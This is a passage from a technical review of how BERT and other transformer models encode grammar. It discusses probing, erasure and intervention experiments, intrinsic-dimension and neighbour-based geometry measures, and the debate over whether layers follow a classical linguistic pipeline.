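| Type of grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | repeated classifiers | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
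| Start of a phrase | repeated classifiers | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The first row is nearly useless as evidence because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys almost all the information, whichever directions they are. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated that version, random removal did even more damage than targeted removal. With the precise methods, random removal was almost harmless, so the loss of 7 to 15 points comes from removing the directions that encode relation types.

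The last row illustrates the difference between information being present and being used. A linear probe detected whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing this information didn't hurt the model's predictions. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much erasing the property hurt predictions, though six cases are too few to rule one out.

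These tests also have a weakness. BERT could see the words it had to identify, and a grammatical label can reveal a lot about a word. Few words other than "the" and "a" are common determiners, for example, so erasing that label also erases part of the word's identity. In the experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, removing parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and left accuracy on verbs unchanged. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, removing parts of speech still lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while random removal lowered it only to 55%. But relation types took up so many directions that removing them could not be meaningfully compared with random removal. The evidence from removal is good for parts of speech and less clear for syntactic relations.

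### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Changing information is a sharper test than erasing it, because we can use grammar to predict the result. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) uses sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy", with "is" masked. The masked verb is outside the relative clause and must agree with "skater". If BERT mistakenly treated the verb as part of the clause, "are" should become more likely, because "officers" is plural.

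They first found eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They used only past-tense verbs in the training sentences so that the directions wouldn't also encode singular and plural. They then changed the hidden state at the masked position in one layer. For example, they changed a component of −0.5 along one of the directions, on the "outside" side, to +2, reversing its sign and multiplying its size by four. They left everything outside the eight directions unchanged.

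In BERT-base, this raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Pushing the state further towards "outside" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it was only 8% to begin with. In sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong form, the same push lowered its probability by up to 16 points.

Several controls support this result. The change had no significant effect when the nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Changes along random directions had only small effects that didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's representation of these clauses is partly abstract.

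Probes could read the clause boundary at every layer, but changing its encoding had the predicted effect only at layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base and 12 to 17 of BERT-large. The other layers may still use the information in a non-linear way that this method can't detect. Hernandez and Andreas removed noun and verb information only after all the layers had run, so they couldn't test whether the layers used it. In this experiment, the later layers received the altered state and used it to compute agreement.

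### Changing the tree itself

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used the structural probe to change the tree in BERT-large, rather than just a clause boundary. They chose sentences with two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

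For each sentence, they took the hidden states from one layer and adjusted them in small steps until the probe's predicted distances matched one of the two trees. They then fed the adjusted states into the remaining layers. Each tree served as a control for the other, because both adjustments use the same probe but should change the model's prediction in opposite directions.

The probes for tree distance shifted the predictions as grammar requires. With the best probe, the tree for "were" made plural verbs more likely than the tree for "was" did at layers 4 to 21. In a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", predictions for the missing word similarly shifted between adverbs such as "suddenly" and pronouns such as "she".

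Two details complicate the link to Hewitt and Manning's geometry. Adjusting the states with the probe for word depth had no consistent effect, although this probe predicted depth well. The best results also came from a three-layer non-linear distance probe rather than the linear one. BERT evidently uses information about which words belong together, but it may not use the squared distances that the linear probe measures. Alternatively, a more flexible probe may just find better ways to change the model's output. Tucker and colleagues note the resemblance to adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that mislead a network, but their method only moves between valid readings.

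They found no consistent effect in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, although probes recovered trees from it equally well. Whether a model uses these trees may therefore depend on its task.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If language models use the trees that probes find, one might expect models with clearer trees to handle grammar better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models, including RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large but not BERT. Of these models, 21 were decoders.

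BLiMP tests grammatical knowledge with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, like "The skaters are happy" and "The skaters is happy", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For encoders, a sentence's score is the sum of its words' log probabilities, each computed with that word masked.

The share of edges the structural probe recovered explained only about 5% of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Two other syntactic probes did no better. Of 13 areas of grammar, only the agreement of words such as "himself" showed a significant link. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meaning predicted scores on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated to it.

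Comparing models is a weak test of whether any one of them uses its trees, since two models that depend equally on their trees could still differ in BLiMP accuracy because of their vocabulary or training data. Agarwal and colleagues also looked within models. For each of four difficult sets, they identified the edge that should matter most, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, 40% to 60% of cases were ones where either the probe found this edge but the model chose the wrong sentence, or the probe missed the edge but the model chose the right one. The figure would be 50% if the probe and the model each succeeded half the time and their successes were unrelated. Probes also rarely recovered noticeably better trees for the sentences that a model judged correctly.

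This is good evidence that a probe score can't replace a test of grammar. It doesn't contradict the interventions, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't change any hidden states. A model might also represent the right edge and then predict the wrong verb for another reason.

They conclude that behavioural tests such as BLiMP are still the best way to assess grammatical knowledge. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) partly supports this. Its probes, trained to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, generally did worse than comparing the probabilities the model gave the two sentences in a pair. But on some BLiMP sets, the probes did better in nearly every model, so the hidden states can contain grammatical information that the probabilities don't reflect.

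### Presence, form and use

The statement that BERT represents syntax trees can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the hidden states contain information about the syntax tree. This is almost trivial, because the sentence determines the tree in most cases, so any hidden states that preserve the sentence also preserve the tree. A more interesting claim is that training makes the tree easier to read from the hidden states, and the comparison with models that have random weights supports this.

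The second claim is that the information has a particular geometric form, in which the squared distance between two words matches their distance in the tree. A probe restricted to this form does well, but its success doesn't rule out other forms. The length of an edge in BERT also varies with the type of relation, so the form is at best approximate.

The strongest claim is that BERT relies on squared distances between hidden states to make predictions. Interventions show that BERT uses clause boundaries and how words are grouped, but they don't show that it uses the distances, because changing the tree changes both the grouping and the distances. A sharper test would move the hidden states so that some edges of the tree become longer while the tree stays the same. BERT's predictions should change if it relies on the distances, but stay much the same if it uses only the grouping.

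## Whether grammar shows in the geometry without a trained probe

If grammar shapes the hidden states themselves, researchers should be able to measure its effects without training a probe on labelled sentences. For example, they can use each token's nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the hidden states around it spread over, and to check whether the token keeps the same neighbours from layer to layer.

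### Dimension from two distances

The intrinsic dimension of a rolled-up sheet of paper is 2, even though each point on it has three coordinates. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and second-nearest neighbour (r₂).

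If the points nearby are evenly spread, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within half that radius is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and 1/1,024 in ten dimensions. In general, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows

P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

where d is the intrinsic dimension. In high dimensions, the two neighbours are therefore almost equally far away. A simple estimate of d is 1 divided by the average natural logarithm of μ. If four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.9, the logarithms average 0.50 and the estimate is 2.

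The ratio of the distances to a point's second and first nearest neighbours doesn't depend on density, because crowding the points together shrinks both distances by the same factor. This only works if the density is roughly constant as far as the second neighbour. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. In one test, points were scattered on a plane and given tiny random shifts in 20 other directions. A sample of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. Larger samples gave higher estimates because neighbouring points were close enough for the shifts to matter. Estimates for real networks may be even less reliable. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue from theory and experiments that the common estimators do not track the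 true dimension of hidden states. Differences between curves are therefore safer to interpret than the estimates themselves.

### Whether neighbours stay neighbours

Two layers can have the same intrinsic dimension and still arrange the tokens differently. Information imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, detects such rearrangements. It takes each token's nearest neighbour at layer A and finds that neighbour's rank at layer B, where rank 1 means it is still the nearest. For N tokens,

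Δ(A → B) = 2 × (average rank at B) / N

With 1,000 tokens, the result is 0.002 if every nearest neighbour stays the nearest, 0.1 if the average rank is 50, and about 1 if the two layers are unrelated.

The measure isn't symmetric. Suppose layer A places tokens by two coordinates, x and y, and layer B keeps only x. Neighbours at A are also close at B, but neighbours at B may be far apart at A because their values of y differ. The imbalance is therefore lower from A to B than from B to A, which indicates that A contains the information in B but B doesn't contain all the information in A.

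### Curves for each part of speech

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, applied both measures to 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words from the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. They compared two encoders, ModernBERT and a version of BigBird (a relative of RoBERTa that accepts long texts), with two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They labelled each word's part of speech with an automatic tagger and kept the eight most common categories. They grouped determiners, pronouns and adpositions (mostly prepositions) as function words, grouped nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content words, and kept proper nouns separate.

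They estimated dimension by counting the neighbours in two balls around each token. If halving the radius reduces the count from 40 to 10, the dimension is 2, and if it reduces the count to 5, the dimension is 3. To get a curve for determiners, they averaged the counts over determiners only, but the neighbours could be any words in the document. They treated information imbalance the same way, so it can change when a determiner moves away from other determiners and towards a noun.

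They conclude that the hidden states of function words spread into more dimensions earlier than those of content words, and also contract earlier. In their interpretation, the extra dimensions let the model represent the various structures a function word could enter, and the model stops using them once it has grouped the words that belong together.

ModernBERT fits this description best. Its function words reach a broad plateau in the middle layers, before the content words peak. Determiners contract sharply at layer 16, where their neighbours also change abruptly. They dip again at layer 19, just before a rearrangement that affects every category.

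In BigBird, by contrast, the dimension for determiners, pronouns and proper nouns falls over the first half of the network, and then all categories peak together at layer 13. Vallisa and colleagues attribute the difference to BigBird's training. Function and content words do not form distinct groups in the decoders either. In Gemma, verbs and adverbs peak with the function words at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peak later. In Llama, adpositions peak as early as layer 4, but all categories peak together at layer 15. The most consistent finding across the four models is that the categories differ most in the early and middle layers and become more alike near the end.

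### The difference between encoders and decoders

In the encoders, a word's neighbours at later layers predict its neighbours at layer 1 better for function words than for other words. In the decoders' middle layers, this prediction is worst for function words. Vallisa and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of attention. In "the dog", an encoder's "the" can attend to "dog" from the first layer, so little needs rearranging later. A decoder can connect the two words only after it has processed "dog".

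This explanation is incomplete, because in a decoder "the" receives no information from "dog" at any layer. The neighbours of "the" can still change, either because other tokens' hidden states move or because its own hidden state comes to represent the word the model expects next. The second possibility would fit Voita and colleagues' finding that models trained to predict the next word lose information about the input word.

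Vallisa and colleagues also report that changes in dimension follow changes in neighbours, but they measured this differently for encoders and decoders. For encoders, they correlated dimension with the imbalance towards the last layer, because the imbalance towards layer 1 levels off almost immediately. For decoders, they used the imbalance towards layer 1, because the last layer mostly encodes the upcoming word. Both choices are reasonable, but part of the reported contrast between the families comes from using different reference layers. Using both layers for all four models would be fairer.

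### What function words absorb

To find out what the rearrangement achieves, Vallisa and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer of the encoders to identify the specialty of 928 medical abstracts. The classifier used the average hidden state of either the content words or the function words. Classification from content words worked well from the start, as one would expect with words such as "tumour". Classification from function words was much worse at first, but it improved steeply around layer 19 and became nearly as good.

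In ModernBERT, this improvement coincided with the point at which determiners were no longer close to their original neighbours. Accuracy was also higher at layers where the dimension was lower, most clearly for function words. The main text describes these as the layers where grammatical role is easiest to read, but the classifier predicted medical specialty. The experiment is good evidence that the hidden states of words like "the" come to reflect a text's topic in the later layers, but this need not involve grammar. An average over all the function words in an abstract could contain topic information from any nearby words, whether or not they are grammatically linked to the function words.

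### Telling function words from content words

In their final experiment, Vallisa and colleagues tested whether a token's geometry alone reveals its word class. They described each of 10,000 tokens by its local dimension at every layer and by the ranks of its nearest neighbours, without the hidden states or the word itself. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate function words from content words, leaving out proper nouns. The F1 score below combines the share of predicted function words that were correct with the share of true function words that the classifier found:

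| Features from | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy, shuffled | F1, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.667 | 0.517 |
| BigBird | 0.811 | 0.731 | 0.615 | 0.393 |
| Gemma-2-2B (decoder) | 0.799 | 0.725 | 0.616 | 0.384 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (decoder) | 0.804 | 0.710 | 0.608 | 0.140 |
| All four together | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.593 | 0.389 |

(The paper's text gives 0.878 as the F1 score, but its table lists this figure as accuracy.)

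The main result, in the last row, combines features from all four models, so it doesn't describe the geometry of any one of them. A single model gives an accuracy of about 0.80. The classifier also learned from labelled tokens, so it is a trained probe, although its input contains much less information than full hidden states.

The shuffled control is a weak baseline. The scores imply that about 37% of the tokens were function words, so always answering "content" would be right 63% of the time, more often than the shuffled classifier in the last row. Always answering "function" would give an F1 of 0.54. The real features still do clearly better than either of these constant answers.

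Shuffling the features within each token destroyed their order but kept their values. With ModernBERT's shuffled features, the classifier still ranked a random function word above a random content word 71% of the time. Part of the difference between the classes must therefore lie in the general size of the features, not in how they change from layer to layer.

Telling apart the seven individual parts of speech was harder. Accuracy was 0.529 with the pooled features, compared with 0.171 after shuffling, and 0.394 with ModernBERT alone.

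### Frequency, repetition and density

Function words differ from content words in more than grammar. They are far more frequent, repeat within a document, and may lie in more crowded regions. Any of these differences could affect a measure based on neighbours.

Vallisa and colleagues control only for density, and only partly. Their estimator cancels out density if it is uniform around each token. But if the copies of "the" form a tight clump, density is not uniform in a neighbourhood that extends past the clump's edge.

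They don't match words for frequency, although frequency is known to matter in BERT. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found that frequent and rare words have significantly different geometry. According to the overview in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024), the hidden states of a frequent word tend to fill a larger sphere than those of a rare word.

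Repetition is probably the most serious problem. Suppose "the" occurs 60 times in a document of 1,218 words, the average length in the study, and every copy stays closer to the other copies than to any other word. Even if the order among the copies changes at random between two layers, the average rank is 30 and the information imbalance is only 0.05. A noun that occurs once has no copies to keep its score low. So the finding that function words in encoders keep their original neighbours could mean only that copies of the same word stay together.

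Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, directly tested the effect of repetition on intrinsic dimension, though only in decoders. They took 10,000 hidden states of nouns and 10,000 of prepositions from Qwen3-8B. The nouns included over 2,600 different words and the prepositions about 43. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. But when the researchers used 25 words from each class, matched for frequency and with 400 occurrences of each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

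Their explanation is that the estimator measures two different things. If a word occurs m times in the sample and the estimator looks at fewer than m neighbours, the neighbours can all be other uses of the same word. The result then describes how much that word varies with context. If the estimator looks further, it must include other words, and the result describes how the vocabulary is arranged. With N hidden states, n different words and k neighbours, the switch should begin at

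n = N / k

With 10,000 hidden states and 100 neighbours, for example, this is 100 different words. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it predicted where the switch began in all eight decoders tested. It also held for a second estimator and for a sample with several parts of speech.

In the study by Vallisa and colleagues, "the" could easily be on one side of this switch and most nouns on the other, since a single document repeats few nouns dozens of times. Their curves for determiners and nouns may then measure different quantities. The same problem affects *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026), which reported that content words in BERT and GPT-2 occupy higher-dimensional regions than short function words. Osman and colleagues point out that the two groups of words in that study also differed in lexical diversity.

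Repetition could help explain why a curve rises and falls across layers, because its effect can change with depth even though a word is repeated equally often at every layer. Osman and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers, almost all the neighbours within reach were uses of the same word. In the last layers, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples. Samples near the switch showed a sharp late peak in dimension, which the researchers consider an artefact of neighbourhoods starting to include other words. Determiners in ModernBERT could contract at layer 16 for a similar reason.

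A better test would compare uses of one word in different roles, such as "that" in "that dog" and in "I saw that". The word and its frequency would be the same, so a difference in geometry would be much better evidence that the geometry reflects grammar. A useful baseline for the classifier would be the number of times each word occurs in the document, since that count alone might separate function words from content words quite well.

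### Clause patterns in BERT

Grammar might also show in whether whole sentences group by structure. Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT*, tested this on BERT-base with 2,000 sentences that GPT-4 had written, 500 for each of four clause patterns:

- Transitive: "The baker baked a cake."
- Ditransitive: "The teacher gave students homework."
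- Caused motion: "The cat chased the mouse into the garden."
- Resultative: "The chef cut the cake into slices."

They standardised each coordinate, which prevents outlier dimensions from dominating, and subtracted the average distance between sentences of different patterns from the average distance between sentences of the same pattern. After rescaling, a score of 0 means no clustering and −1 means very strong clustering. The score needs labels but no training. The result depended on which token they examined:

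| Token | Clustering at the input | Clustering through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | minimal | strongest in layers 2–4, weaker in 5–7, slightly stronger again in 8–12 |
| Determiner, subject | intermediate | roughly constant |
| Verb | intermediate | increases steadily up to layer 12 |
| Object | none | increases markedly from layer 5, strongest at layer 10 |

The early peak therefore belongs to the start marker, and the verb and the object show the opposite trend.

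Simple cues could explain much of the start marker's clustering. Only the caused-motion and resultative sentences contain prepositions, and the ditransitive sentences have a third as many determiners as the caused-motion ones. Ramezani and colleagues compared matching words across sentences to reduce such effects, but the start marker can attend to every word. They report that randomising the sentence structure weakened the clusters. This shows that structure matters, but not that the model represents the four patterns themselves. The paper is also inconsistent about whether they fine-tuned BERT on these sentences first.

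Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, repeated the analysis with 800 sentences from published fiction. They replaced the transitive pattern with the "way" construction, as in "He fought his way to the top". Clustering of the start marker was strongest at layer 4, then weakened slightly and levelled off. The early peak therefore also appears in natural text, but without the partial recovery in the late layers.

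The clustering was weak even at its strongest. The score at layer 4 was about −0.072, meaning sentences with the same pattern were only about 10% closer together than sentences with different patterns. The "way" construction formed the most compact cluster, but all its sentences contain the word "way", so its compactness may be another effect of repetition.

Both studies also trained linear probes, which identified the pattern with over 90% accuracy from layer 2 onwards, even at layers where the clusters were faint. This could happen if, for example, two patterns differed by six standard deviations on one coordinate and not at all on the other 767. A probe would separate them almost perfectly, but hidden states with different patterns would be only about 1% farther apart on average than those with the same pattern. Untrained measures can therefore miss grammatical information that takes up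 a small part of the space. When they detect it, the information accounts for a noticeable share of the distances between hidden states.

### Rise and fall in protein and image models

Transformers trained on other kinds of data show a clearer rise and fall in dimension. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied ESM-2, which restores masked amino acids in proteins, and iGPT, which predicts the next piece of an image.

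In three sizes of ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers and rose back towards its input value at the end. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final rise to masked training, which requires the model to recover individual tokens. Voita and colleagues observed a similar reconstruction of tokens in a masked-word model. In the two larger versions of iGPT, the dimension peaked at 28 and 32, dropped to 22 about 40% of the way through the network, and then rose to a second, lower peak.

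Around the early peak in dimension in ESM-2, each layer replaced about half of a protein's nearest neighbours, but on the plateau each layer of the larger models kept over 90% of them. Related proteins also lay closest together on the plateau. On average, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours there belonged to the same broad family, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer.

These curves result from training. The curve was flat in an untrained iGPT, and in ESM-2 the early peak developed first and the low plateau later. Vallisa and colleagues did not include untrained models, so it is unclear how much of their curves comes from the architecture.

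Each point in the protein and image study is also the average of a whole sequence, whereas Vallisa and colleagues measured individual words. A rise and fall in ESM-2 is therefore little evidence about the path of one word through BERT. Language models may not follow the same pattern even for whole sequences. In early tests of two decoders on movie-review sentences, Valeriani and colleagues found no second peak like iGPT's in GPT-2 XL, but three peaks in Llama 2 70B.

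## Whether the order of layers follows the order of linguistic analysis

Older language software often labelled each word's part of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that information about these stages appears in BERT's layers in the same order. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) found surface features such as sentence length in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. In 2025, Li and Subramani still described this order as established. If it holds, a token's layer trajectory passes through recognisable stages.

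### Locating a task in the layers

Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT for eight tasks. Three cover word class and syntax: parts of speech, phrases and dependencies. The other five cover named entity types, semantic roles (who did what), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as acting deliberately) and relations (such as that between a thing and its destination).

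They located each task in two ways. The first gives the probe a weighted sum of the hidden states from all layers and lets it learn the weights s(l), which are positive and sum to 1. The average layer under these weights is the centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

The second trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(l) is the gain in score from adding layer l, then

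expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

This leaves out whatever can already be predicted from the input vectors, which is a lot for some tasks. The input vectors alone were enough to identify the part of speech for 89% of words.

In BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base gave roughly the same order. But the layers used for different tasks overlapped heavily. For many tasks, the largest performance gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned layer weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The weights for relations and proto-roles were almost uniform across the network. They suggest that most cases can be resolved early from shallow cues and that only the difficult ones need the later layers.

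Single sentences also departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "toronto" means a team, the semantic role came before the entity type. Tenney and colleagues report on their conference poster that by layer 2 or 3 the probes of BERT-base identified "toronto" as the one being smoked, but changed its type from a place to an organisation only over layers 3 to 7.

### How an average layer can suggest a sequence

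Suppose three tasks each gain 12 points over the 12 layers of a model:

| | Where the gains occur | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 points at each of layers 1–4 | 2.5 |
| Task B | 1 point at every layer | 6.5 |
| Task C | 6 points at layer 6 and 6 at layer 7 | 6.5 |

A and B both begin at layer 1, but their averages suggest that the model finishes A before it starts B. B and C have the same average, although only C has a stage of its own. The centre of gravity has the same problem. Uniform weights over the input and 24 layers of BERT-large give a centre of 12, so relations and proto-roles, whose weights are nearly uniform, fall near the middle by default.

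The choice of test examples can also reverse the order. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) measured how many words each example spans, such as the distance between a verb and its object. In BERT-base, the expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations rose when the examples had longer spans.

Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 2 for short spans and 5 for long ones, while entities have 3 and 6. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if 80% of the dependencies are long and 80% of the entities are short, the averages over all examples reverse the order, with 4.4 for dependencies and 3.6 for entities. Slobodkin and colleagues showed that the same reversal is possible with BERT's real values for these two tasks.

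Varying the mix of span lengths could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders. One example of these orders still starts with phrases, dependencies and semantic roles. Span length therefore explains part of the sequence, but probably not all of it.

### Ten tasks on the start marker

Jawahar and colleagues probed every layer of BERT-base separately on ten tasks about whole sentences. The last column below lists the layers that scored within one percentage point of the best:

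| Task | Their label | Best layer | Accuracy there | Layers within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2% | 2–3 |
| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 4 | 69.8% | 4–5 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3% | 2, 5, 6 |
| Main phrases of the sentence | syntactic | 7 | 84.1% | 6–9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | syntactic | 9 | 87.0% | 9–12 |
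| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0% | 5–12 |
| Subject singular or plural | semantic | 6 | 88.1% | 6–10 |
| Object singular or plural | semantic | 7 | 82.2% | 4–9 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random? | semantic | 12 | 65.2% | 11–12 |
| Two joined clauses swapped? | semantic | 9 | 78.7% | 9–10 |

Surface features are clearly easiest to read from the early layers, and accuracy on sentence length falls to 69.5% at layer 12. The syntactic and semantic tasks are much harder to separate by layer. Tense, for example, is almost equally easy to read from any layer after the fourth.

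These probes used only the hidden state of the start marker, so the table shows when information reaches that token, which may be later than when it appears in the words themselves. Another test in the same paper suggests this. Jawahar and colleagues clustered phrases by the hidden states of their first and last tokens, without training a probe. The clusters matched syntactic phrase types, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 (1 is a perfect match). The score fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 from layer 7 onwards.

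They also tested whether the hidden state of a masked verb reveals if the verb should be singular or plural. Layer 8 was best when at most two nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, and layer 9 when there were three or four. Harder cases of the same task thus needed one more layer, which fits the effect of span length.

### The challenge from Niu, Lu and Penn

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested both sets of results statistically. For Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks, they correlated each task's best layer with the expected order of surface, syntax and meaning, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.60 for all ten tasks, but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks.

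The second figure depends on counting the three tense and number tasks as semantic. A reviewer pointed out that tense and number are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues accepted this. If these tasks count as syntactic, the same calculation without the surface tasks gives 0.60 instead of 0.27, because neither of the two remaining semantic tasks peaks earlier than any syntactic one. Two tasks are too few to establish or reject a pipeline.

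For Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, the expected order had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected layer but only 0.32 with the centre of gravity, which was not statistically significant. The expected order correlated almost as strongly with how concentrated the gains were (−0.87), so tasks expected to come late also tend to have more evenly spread gains, like task B in the invented example. The largest gain came within the first four layers in all eight tasks, and at layer 1 in six of them. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

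They also call it a fallacy to average layer numbers, because the numbers give only an order. This objection is weaker, since each layer is one step of computation and an average number of steps is therefore meaningful, though it doesn't measure the spread.

Their own probe, GridLoc, learns weights over both tokens and layers, and computes them separately for each sentence. They ran it on the ten tasks in BERT-base with 20 random starting points and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. The correlation with the expected order was 0.50 across all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface tasks, close to their earlier result. The most heavily weighted layer varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of up to 2.4 layers for a single task, and changed with the random starting point.

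The choice of token was more stable. The probe for tense put most of its weight on the verb at nearly every layer, for instance, and the probe for subject number on the subject. Tree depth was the exception. Its probe relied on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3, so different word classes, which belong to the same stage of the supposed pipeline, were useful at different depths. (These figures are themselves averages of layer numbers.)

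*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found that even within part-of-speech tagging, the information was spread over different parts of the network, both in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT.

### Other encoders

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) pointed out a flaw in the learned weights used to compute the centre of gravity. If one layer's hidden states are much shorter than those of other layers, the probe has to give that layer a larger weight to use it. The problem is small in BERT, whose hidden states have similar lengths at every layer, but severe in XLNet, a model trained to predict words in random order.

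Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer of the base versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on five tasks, measuring how well its hidden states compress the labels. In all three models, compression rose towards the middle layers and fell near the end. Linguistic information was concentrated earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA. They suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some of this information in the last layers in order to restore the input words, whereas ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced words, which depends more on context. Since the location of linguistic information varies with the model, and probably with the training objective, it is unlikely to follow from the nature of language alone.

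### An argument without probes

One of the critics has come closest to a reply. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) report a pattern that they say supports the view that syntax comes in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. They trained no probe to find it. For each token, they compute the cosine between its hidden state and that of every other token in the text, then test whether these cosines predict the lengths of the hidden states. If hidden states that point in a similar direction to the token's tend to be shorter, they call the token a repelling magnet. If they tend to be longer, they call it an attracting magnet.

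In tests of BERT and four decoders on 100 paragraphs, function words were usually repelling magnets in the early layers, and magnet strength had a correlation of up to 0.8 with the distinction between function and content words. The correlation declined with depth, and in BERT's late layers most strong magnets were attracting. Replacing the strong early magnets in a fine-tuned BERT with zeros reduced its accuracy on parts of speech from 91% to below 10% but did little harm to semantic tasks. Replacing the strong late magnets harmed semantic tasks but had little effect on part-of-speech accuracy.

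This is stronger evidence than a probe score because the test changes what the model does, but it has two weaknesses. First, erasing tokens affects some tasks more directly than others. Part-of-speech tagging needs an answer for every token, including the erased ones, while judging whether a review is positive can do without "the" and "was". Second, the magnets may be a side effect of BERT's outlier coordinates. A coordinate that dominates the cosines also affects the lengths, and its size in BERT depends on word frequency, so frequent function words would stand out. Repeating the test without the outlier coordinates would show whether the magnets have another cause.

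### Where useful information peaks in newer comparisons

Two studies from 2026 compare how useful layers are across many models, but for practical tasks rather than linguistic analysis. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 models on 13 datasets. Twelve of the models are encoders trained to predict masked words or with similar objectives, including BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base, DeBERTa-v3-base and ModernBERT-base.

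These encoders generally peaked in the late-middle layers, but across all the models, the best layer depended heavily on how the researchers turned a text into one vector. When they averaged the tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs. When they used the start marker, it was in the last third in 67% of runs. Evidently, the same information can be available in the word vectors in early layers and reach the start marker only in later ones. This is another reason for caution about the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues.

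Batra and colleagues then tried to predict the best layer from geometry, without labels. Their index favours layers whose hidden states spread over many directions, have no extremely weak directions and have a high intrinsic dimension. It also rewards departure from a simple power law in the strength of successive directions, and has a built-in preference for layers about 80% of the way through the model. The table gives results for the encoders:

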